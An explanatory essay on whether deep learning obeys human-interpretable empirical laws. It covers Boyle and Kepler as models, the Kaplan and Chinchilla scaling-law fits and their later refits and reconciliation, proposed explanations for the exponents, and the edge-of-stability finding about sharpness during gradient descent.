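# Human-interpretable scientific laws for machine learning systems

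## What a law of machine learning would have to be

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes out. The best-known systems of this kind, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Engineers can build these networks and usually improve them, but they found most of their methods by trial and error. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) likens this to flight before anyone understood lift and to astronomy before Kepler. One open question in that work is how much data a network needs to reach a given level of performance.

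An empirical law would answer a question like that. It is a stated relation between measured quantities that holds across many systems, whether or not anyone can derive it. Its range of validity is the set of systems and conditions in which researchers have shown it to hold. People can reason with such a law only if its quantities are human-interpretable, meaning that each has a stated measurement procedure and a meaning a person can grasp. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that networks already obey several simple laws and that a wider theory, which they call learning mechanics, is forming around them.

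### How a neural network trains

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system (one built on networks of many layers) by four components. The architecture is the form of the function, a chain of simple operations that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog". These operations use numbers called parameters, or weights, and large modern networks have hundreds of billions of them. The data are examples that each pair an input with the right output. The objective is the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the examples and that training is meant to lower. The learning rule determines how the parameters change at each step.

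The basic learning rule is gradient descent. For each parameter the computer works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. It then moves the parameter the opposite way:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is the factor that sets how far the parameters move at each step.

A toy network has a single parameter, w, and its output is w times its input. Its only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is 4 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. The next step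 takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and ten more steps bring w within a hundredth of 3, where the loss is zero.

The learning rate matters even in this toy case. At 0.25, the first step moves w to 5, where the output is 10 and the loss is 16 again. The next step returns w to 1, and it keeps alternating between these two values forever. At any higher rate, the loss grows. This limit depends on how strongly the loss curves. In the toy case the curvature is the same everywhere (the second derivative is 8), but the loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest of these curvatures at the current parameters is called the sharpness, formally the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.

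The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses and the network does not learn. The network's width, the number of units in each layer, is another. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run.

A low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on new ones. The toy network with w = 3 answers 15 when the input is 5, and its training loss can't be used to tell whether 15 is right. Test error is the network's error on examples that played no part in training, and generalization means performing well on those as well as on the training examples. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture for students, points out that training minimizes the training error, while people want the test error to be small. The textbook *Theory of Deep Learning* defines the ideal version of test error as the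 expected loss, an average over the whole probability distribution from which the examples come. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs or all English sentences, so researchers estimate this average on held-out examples. To compare many models, they often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which each model is scored. Even the most basic quantity in the field is therefore an estimate that varies somewhat with the test set.

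### Boyle's law, and three things that a law is not

Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas at a constant temperature times its volume stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar et al., 2023), a survey of opinions, Preetum Nakkiran offered this law as a model for the study of neural networks. He pointed out that it was not exactly correct and that nobody could justify it physically until much later, but that it captured something real and helped lead to thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. He concluded that researchers should be open to theories of deep learning that are at first less rigorous and less precise than they would like.

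Boyle's law becomes less accurate at high pressure, where the product of pressure and volume stops being constant because real molecules take up room and attract each other. An engineer who knows this can still use the law at ordinary pressures. A law can therefore be useful without being exact, if we know where it starts to fail.

Boyle's law is also a simple example of a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. That power, called the exponent, is −1 in Boyle's law. Kepler's third law of planetary motion is also a power law. The time a planet takes to orbit the sun varies as its distance to the power 3/2, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long. On logarithmic axes, any power law gives a straight line with the exponent as its slope. This makes power laws easy to spot, but it also makes it rather easy to mistake other relations for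 them.

Much of the older theory of machine learning consists of generalization bounds, which are theorems proving that, under certain assumptions, a network's error on new data cannot exceed its training error by more than some amount. The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* contrasts these bounds with empirical laws. A correct proof settles whether a bound is true, and no experiment can refute it, whereas an empirical law has no proof, and a single well-run experiment inside its supposed range can count against it. But a true bound can still permit an error rate of 100 per cent, in which case it gives an engineer no information about how a particular network will perform. Simon and colleagues therefore prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst one.

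A law describes how a system behaves without describing its mechanism, meaning the system's parts and how they produce that behaviour. Boyle needed no account of molecules to state his gas law. Mechanistic interpretability research looks for mechanisms inside trained networks by trying to identify their computations and features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though the word has no agreed formal definition. Nakkiran doubts that this research can ever explain trained networks completely. He does not expect anyone to write by hand a program that performs close to the strongest trained models without having seen any data. A law requires much less than a complete explanation, so it could be found even if no such explanation is possible.

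In the same survey, Kyunghyun Cho drew a comparison with medicine. Nobody knows exactly how most drugs work in the body, he said, but doctors prescribe them because randomized trials have established that they help with a particular condition in a particular population. Knowing a drug's mechanism would let doctors guess better which other patients it might help, and would make some trials unnecessary. Similarly, a well-tested law without a known mechanism is reliable for the kinds of network on which people tested it, but applying it to a new kind is a guess until somebody runs the experiment or finds the mechanism.

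A one-off finding, such as a neat curve relating two quantities in one network trained on one collection of images, is an observation that may be the beginning of a law, but most of the work of establishing that law remains. In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) identified the formulation and testing of hypotheses, and estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty, as missing from machine learning research. Statistical uncertainty is the scatter between repeated runs, such as runs with different random starting parameters. Systematic uncertainty comes from errors that all the runs share, such as wrong labels in the test set, so repeating the runs does not reveal it. Without both estimates, a reader cannot tell whether a second network whose results fall 5 per cent off the curve confirms the relation or refutes it.

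### Quantities that people can measure and understand

To be measurable, a quantity needs a procedure that gives different researchers the same result, within a stated error. Test loss qualifies once a researcher names the test set and the formula for the loss. Sharpness has an exact mathematical definition, so it also qualifies if the researcher says on which data the loss was computed. "Feature learning" meets this standard less well because, although the term is common in the theory of neural networks, Simon and colleagues report that its definition is much debated. Everybody agrees only that the network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) must change during training. Two laboratories measuring how much feature learning took place could therefore follow different definitions and get different answers without either making a mistake.

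Meaning is harder to define. Zachary Lipton, another contributor to the 2023 survey, called interpretability possibly one of the most confused topics in machine learning. He described papers that invoke trust, fairness or insight and then measure something only loosely related to any of them. It would be easier to count an equation as interpretable if it is short.

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that this does not work. They study programs that search data for the laws of physical systems, rather than laws about machine learning itself, but the problem is the same. All sixteen earlier works they tabulated from that field took interpretability to involve sparsity, meaning a compact expression made of familiar functions. Only two also required an understanding of the physical mechanism.

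One of their counterexamples is a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other. Suppose a program finds that the end moves by a distance u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants fitted to the data. A specialist in solid mechanics can immediately interpret the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as a stiffening that sets in as the beam changes shape. The specialist will also notice that, by this equation, increasing the force beyond some point would move the end less, and will distrust the equation there. All of this understanding comes from what the specialist already knew. If F were instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test, and u the student's score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but nobody could say what the two terms represent or at what point the formula stops making sense.

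Rowan and Doostan argue that an equation's length does not determine whether it is interpretable. A formula for the energy stored in a stretched material may be long and ugly, but engineers still know what it is for, because it links deformation to energy. A short, unexpected term in an equation for the spread of a chemical may be predictive but mean nothing to anyone. Researchers in this field like to cite Kepler as their model. His laws were short and predicted very well, but he had no idea why they held. On Rowan and Doostan's account, the laws became interpretable only about seventy years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the inverse square law of gravity.

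They therefore define a learned model as interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model that can be derived that way, as the energy formula does. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer takes thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives it from something deeper. Short equations still have some value, because someone is more likely to find a derivation for a short equation than for a long one.

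The argument against sparsity is convincing, but the replacement is too strict for an empirical law. By this definition, Boyle's law and Kepler's laws were uninterpretable when people first discovered and used them. It seems better to ask separately whether the quantities have a meaning and whether the relation has an explanation. Kepler's quantities, the length of a planet's year and the size of its orbit, had a clear meaning from the start, and the explanation came later. The student example shows the limits of requiring only meaningful quantities. Everybody understands hours of study and test scores, but the constant λ₂ means nothing in particular, so a person could use the law to predict scores without knowing what would change the constant.

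Another difficulty in applying the definition to networks is that everything a network does follows trivially from the four components of training, which are the obvious candidates for basic principles. Running the program produces the behaviour but doesn't explain it. A derivation that helps people has to be short enough for a person to follow, so brevity is a requirement after all, but for the derivation.

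### Why a complete record is not enough

Neural networks seem unusually well suited to this kind of science. Their learning rules are written in the code, whereas an astronomer has to infer the equations of motion from observations. As Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every step. They can intervene more freely than in most sciences, for example by repeating an experiment with one setting changed.

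But someone can have a complete record of a system without understanding it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tests this on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level. The researchers recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, then applied the standard techniques of neuroscience to the record. They asked how much closer these techniques brought them to understanding the processor, which the complete data alone had left open.

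Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. The parameters interact nonlinearly, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters. Following hundreds of billions of parameters one by one is nearly hopeless. The data pose a separate problem, since anyone can look at each example and still have no simple description of the whole collection.

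Physicists usually deal with such cases by ignoring the individual parts. Pressure is an aggregate over an enormous number of molecular collisions, and Boyle's law holds for the aggregate. Flow in a pipe, an example Simon and colleagues also use, requires a less obvious quantity. The path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult to predict, but the Reynolds number is enough to tell whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. This number is the product of the fluid's speed, its density and the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's viscosity, so nobody would have found it by plotting speed alone.

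The quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely are likewise aggregates over many weights or many examples, most obviously test loss. But as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, most aggregates follow no simple and general law, or at least do not seem to until somebody plots them against the right quantity. The Reynolds number shows why it is worth continuing to look for that quantity, though a failed search never proves that there was nothing to find. Since researchers can compute almost any statistic from a network, some pairs of statistics will fall on a straight line by chance. A relation picked out of thousands of plots therefore needs testing on networks that were not used to find it. Alex Smola said in the 2023 survey that understanding functions of this general type is "mission impossible", but he was willing to look for simple proxies as long as nobody mistakes them for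 the truth.

This suggests several questions to ask of any claimed law. What quantities does it relate, and would another laboratory measure the same values? What equation connects them, and how many of its constants were fitted to data? Does the evidence include predictions that researchers made before measuring the results? Over what range of networks, datasets and sizes does the relation hold, and what happens outside that range? If there is an explanation, can the constants be derived from it, or only the shape of the curve? What can a person do with the law that they could not do as well by training the network and measuring the result?

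## Scaling laws: how loss falls with size, data and compute

Scaling laws are the best-known candidates for laws of machine learning. They relate a network's loss on new examples to its number of parameters, its number of training examples and the amount of compute used to train it. Most of the research concerns language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions. A loss of 2 means that the actual next token typically got a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction.

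### From learning curves to a formula

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power of the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) checked this on real applications at the technology company Baidu. They cut each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and for each subset searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. The work used roughly 50 years of processor time.

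| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 6% |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 8% |
| Recognizing speech | −0.299 | 19% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | −0.309 | 19% |

Error followed a power law in every domain, but with a much flatter slope than the theory predicted. (With an exponent of −0.5, doubling the data would cut the error by 29 per cent.) The slope hardly depended on the network. Two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within 1 per cent of each other. Making one of them deeper reduced its accuracy by about 1.5 per cent, but it still improved at the same rate with more data.

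From the start, these curves held only over a limited range. With fewer than about 25 photographs per type of object, the networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, error has to level off at some minimum, if only because some test examples have wrong labels. Hestness and colleagues saw this only in toy problems, because none of their real datasets was big enough.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to model size and compute. They mainly trained transformers, the architecture of nearly all later language models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither of the other two quantities limited performance, loss fell as a power law with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5 per cent. The compute trend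 held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered very little. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

None of these three power laws has a minimum, so each of them would eventually predict a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not happen. The formula that most researchers now use has a minimum built in. It comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

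L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor with unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, nobody can be certain whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

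### Fitting the five constants

To fit the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each run gives one data point, made up of the model's size, the amount of data and the final loss. The learning rate fell tenfold along a smooth curve during each run, reaching its lowest value when the data ran out. No model trained on the same text more than about once, so the team could measure the loss on each new batch before training on it and didn't need a separate test set.

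The researchers then searched by computer for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. They compared the logarithms of the losses, using a score that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few unusual runs wouldn't dominate the fit. Because this score has many local minima where a search can get stuck, they started from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

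They also estimated the best model size in two ways that don't need the formula. One was to find which of their runs had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The other was to fix nine compute budgets, train models of many sizes with each, and find the lowest point on each curve of loss against size. Both methods are simpler, but they only describe models with the ideal balance of size and data. The research organization Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, considers the formula the most useful of the three methods because it gives a loss for any combination of size and data.

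### Splitting a compute budget

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute, C, can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. For each token, a transformer does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to compute the gradients. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so with C fixed, doubling N means halving D.

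Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone. Setting its slope to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is the improvement from a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side is the improvement from the same percentage increase in data. Both increases cost the same compute. If the two sides differ, the laboratory can lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N gives

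N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best amount of data then grows as C to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73, which implies that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times as large but use less than double the data. Developers largely followed that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

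The 2022 estimates implied that Gopher was about four times too big for the compute used to train it. To test this prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large evaluation collection and did better on most benchmarks. But Chinchilla also used a better version of the training algorithm and stored its weights more precisely. These changes alone lowered the loss in a smaller comparison, so they may explain some of Chinchilla's advantage. In a separate small experiment that gives cleaner evidence, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the new recommendation, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the old one, when each was trained with 10^21 operations.

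### One model, two sets of coefficients

The formula also predicts Chinchilla's loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both terms to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 points from a published chart, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They left out five runs with extremely little data for their size. Fitting the remaining 240 gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows what each set of constants predicts for Chinchilla.

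| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 2024 refit with the five omitted runs | 1.890 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

The printed constants and the refit give total losses that differ by only about 2 per cent, even though their values of B differ by a factor of five. The components of the total differ much more. A larger model with more data could still lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.25 according to the printed constants, but by only 0.16 according to the refit. The irreducible loss, E, has the clearest meaning of the five constants, since it is supposed to be the unpredictability of text itself, but nobody can measure it directly. It is whatever remains after the other terms have been fitted, so any error in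 those terms ends up in E.

Besiroglu and colleagues established, with help from the original team, that the 2022 fit went wrong for two reasons. First, the 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the score so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. The second mistake also made the paper's range for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. That level of certainty would have required about 600,000 training runs.

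With the printed constants, the two sides of the balance condition for Chinchilla are 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, so the formula implies that the model should have been smaller and trained for longer. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the optimum under the 2022 formula is about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. With the refit constants, both sides are 0.028, and the optimal model for Chinchilla's compute budget has about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, which is almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues built. The refit formula therefore agrees with the two methods that didn't use the formula, which is better evidence for the refit than a closer fit to the same points would be.

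The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is often quoted without its conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. The refitted formula, unlike the rule of thumb, can be used to calculate the trade-off. By this formula, a model half the ideal size needs about 2.5 times as much data to reach the same loss. Training it takes 26 per cent more compute, but each use costs about half as much. This is a good trade for a popular model, and developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

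### What counts as the size of a model

It took longer to explain why the 2020 and 2022 papers disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through the runs, when the learning rate was still high. A model measured at that point has a higher loss than one whose schedule was timed to end there. Short training therefore looked less effective than it was, which made using compute for more parameters seem better.

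That argument is plausible, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler cause. A language model uses a table to turn each token into a list of numbers, and the table's entries, called embedding parameters, are also adjusted in training. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of N because, without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter.

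Counting the embeddings makes little difference in a large model. Pearce and Song used the dimensions of the models in the 2022 study to find that the total number of parameters is roughly N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. When N is a billion, the embeddings add less than 5 per cent. They make up about half the total when N is 10 million, and more than four fifths when it is one million. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were in this lower range, where multiplying N by ten multiplies the total by much less.

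Pearce and Song rewrote the 2022 formula with the 2020 definition of size and simulated 20 models spanning the 2020 range. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning rate schedule had a much smaller effect, and in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, but these models are too small to show that schedules matter as little for large ones. Kaplan and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps of every run, which is too long for small models and makes them look less efficient than they are.

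Both groups measured something real, each using a stated procedure. With the embeddings left out, the exact relation between the best model size and compute is a curve. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a straight line to one stretch of it, so their 2020 power law held only locally. Their advice failed when developers extended that line to models a hundred times larger.

The 2020 and 2022 exponents also differ because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the whole loss falls as N to the power −0.076, whereas the exponent of about −0.34 in the 2022 formula applies only to the part of the loss that depends on size. With unlimited data in the refitted formula, the whole loss falls with a local exponent of about −0.11 at 100 million parameters and −0.06 at a billion, and the 2020 value lies between the two.

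### Where the law bends

Even with every parameter counted, the relation isn't perfectly straight. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the small, middle and large thirds of their best runs, and the slopes differed. The bend suggests that at very large compute budgets the best models are even smaller than their formula implies. They left the bend out of the formula and listed it as a limitation. They also never trained for more than about one pass through their text, so the fit doesn't cover models trained on the same data many times. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies with the text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work from 2024 in which higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter.

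Some bends come from poor training. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, the loss of language models drifted above the power law on the largest datasets, and adjusting the learning rate and the number of examples per step closed much of the gap. They recommend using deviations from the law to detect such problems. This is useful for engineering, but if people blame every deviation on bad settings, no experiment can count against the law. To avoid that, researchers would need to decide before the run how much tuning is enough.

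The formula itself is also open to question. It adds separate terms for size and data, so doubling the data reduces loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Kaplan and colleagues had used a coupled form, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with a new coupled one on several published sets of runs. In one set, both fit almost perfectly, accounting for 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation in loss. But on models larger than any used in the fit, the 2022 formula's error was about three times as large as the coupled formula's. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the same grid of runs and used to predict the most distant runs, it was six times as large. When they were fitted to the full grid, they did about equally well on those distant runs. A near-perfect fit to the available runs is therefore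 weak evidence that a formula has the right form.

Even a correct formula might not settle the forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard search to fit the 2022 formula to four published sets of runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions for 300 times the largest compute in each set. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this difference comes from the search, which often stopped well short of the best possible fit. But in an artificial dataset, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75.

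These factors are large partly because the curve is so flat. With the refitted exponents and an ideal split, the loss above E falls as compute to the power −0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. A small difference in the loss that two curves predict for a given budget therefore becomes a large difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

This helps reconcile the result with the most impressive forecast in the field. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of its results, and calls it highly accurate. The formula had only three constants, and all the runs followed the same training method. OpenAI also predicted the loss for a known compute budget, which is easier than predicting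 how much compute is needed to reach a loss that no model has yet achieved.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy is to publish the whole range of good fits. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could give, and discards every box that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit. The remaining boxes give guaranteed upper and lower limits for the forecast if the formula has the right form. Besiroglu and colleagues had already estimated the uncertainty in a more ordinary way. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, with the familiar figure of 20 near the middle of that range.

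### Why the loss should follow a power law

Hoffmann and colleagues had a theoretical reason for the shape of their formula. The loss of any trained model splits exactly into the loss of a perfect predictor, the extra loss of the best possible network of that size, and the extra loss from training that network on limited data. Older theorems suggest that the second and third parts could shrink with exponents of about one half. The measured exponents are smaller, so this argument supports the three terms but doesn't predict the right exponents. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the exponents, and three of them have versions simple enough to check against the measurements.

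The geometric explanation relies on the fact that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but most combinations of pixels look like static. Suppose real examples lie on a surface with d dimensions. If D examples are spread over it, the distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d). In a square field, where d = 2, planting a hundred times as many trees puts them ten times closer together. If the network in effect draws straight lines between its training examples, its error at a new point grows as the square of the distance between neighbours. The loss grows roughly as the square of the error, so it falls as D^(−4/d). A network with N parameters can divide the surface into a number of patches proportional to N, which gives the same exponent for size.

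This would explain why the exponent depends on the task and hardly on the network. It also predicts that α and β should be equal, whatever the value of d. In the refit they are 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the prediction holds. But dimension can't fully explain the exponents. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of −0.309 for the network's first guess being wrong and −0.488 for all of its first five guesses being wrong, even though the photographs, and so their geometry, were the same in both cases. And unless someone measures d independently, the explanation only replaces one unknown number with another.

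Another explanation is that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, from closing a bracket to knowing the capital of Mongolia, and some are needed far more often than others. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s). A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^−s. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, then α = s. If a network must also see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, n grows only as D^(1/(1+s)), so β = s/(1+s).

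In the simple version of this explanation, β should be smaller than α. The unrounded 2022 value of α, 0.339, implies a β of 0.253, and the fitted β was 0.285. The refit's α implies a β of 0.258, but its fitted β is 0.366, about five standard errors higher. The corrected constants are therefore evidence against this simple version and for the geometric explanation, whereas the original constants somewhat favoured the simple version. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists had used the 2022 estimates in this kind of work. The refit isn't secure either, since restoring the five omitted runs raises β to 0.45 and more than doubles its standard error.

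Superposition gives a third explanation, which concerns only model size. A network of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. If each feature has its own direction in that space, at most m of these directions can be at right angles to each other. Language has far more than m features, so some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. The average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m. If this interference causes most of the size term, doubling the width should halve that term, whatever the data are like.

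Developers usually enlarge a transformer by increasing its depth in proportion to its width m, so the number of parameters N grows as the cube of m. A size term proportional to 1/m is therefore proportional to N^(−1/3). The measured exponents, 0.339 in 2022 and 0.348 in the refit, are both close to one third. This prediction is stronger than the geometric one because it gives a specific exponent in advance, without any measurement of the data.

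But a single agreement could be a coincidence, and Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on network shape are a problem for the interference explanation. Their 6-layer network was 2.7 times as wide as the 48-layer one, so its interference should have been much lower, yet the losses were within 3 per cent of each other. A network with so few layers could lose something else that cancels the gain. Increasing only the width, with the depth fixed at a large value, would test this. N would then grow roughly as the square of the width, and if the explanation is right, the exponent should rise from one third to one half.

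These explanations don't exclude each other, since overlapping features could set the exponent for size while the geometry or the tasks set the one for data. All of them concern only the part of the loss above E, so applying them requires subtracting the right E. For language, the geometric argument gives a dimension of about 11 with the refitted β and about 61 with the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured without subtracting anything. None of the three explanations gives the values of A, B or E, which a laboratory also needs to plan a training run. Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among the best evidence for a coming theory, but still list predicting them as an open problem.

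## The edge of stability: a law about training

Scaling laws predict the loss that a network reaches by the end of training, and another candidate law describes what happens during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, in which each step uses the gradient averaged over all the training examples. They measured the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, throughout training. With a learning rate of r, the sharpness rose to about 2/r and then stayed at or just above that value while the loss kept falling. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the state that follows it the edge of stability.

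This law has no fitted constants, whereas the scaling formula has five. Once the experimenter chooses r, the law gives the level at which the sharpness will settle.

### Where the threshold comes from

The number 2/r comes from a calculation on the simplest possible loss, the curve ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. The slope at x is sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

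new x = x − r × sx = (1 − rs)x

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − rs. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means that s is less than 2/r. If s is larger, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The toy network with a single parameter alternated between two values forever at a learning rate of 0.25 because its curvature was 8, which is exactly 2/0.25.

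With r = 0.01, the threshold is 200. If s is 150, the factor is −0.5. Starting from a distance of 1, x goes to −0.5, then 0.25, and after ten steps the distance is about a thousandth. If s is 210, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows to 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty.

A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature, and x behaves in each direction as it does on the simple curve. Gradient descent diverges if any curvature exceeds 2/r, so stability depends only on the largest one, called the sharpness. Near any given point, a quadratic closely approximates the loss of a real network. Standard optimization theory therefore assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/r, which guarantees that each step lowers the loss.

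### What the experiments found

The main example in the 2021 work was a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The parameters then swung back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, each swing larger than the last, as in the calculation with s = 210. After about 215 steps, the swings made the loss jump. But training didn't diverge. The loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, though it often rose for a few steps at a time.

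Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven simple image networks, training each with squared error and with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that language models also use. They also tested a transformer trained on text, networks fitted to artificial data, and three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. For the eleven simple networks, they chose learning rates so that the values of 2/r were evenly spaced between the initial sharpness and the highest sharpness the network reached when trained with tiny steps. In each case the sharpness levelled off at or near the predicted value.

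In one intervention, they trained a network at r = 2/200 until it reached the edge, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down, and that it hadn't stopped rising by itself.

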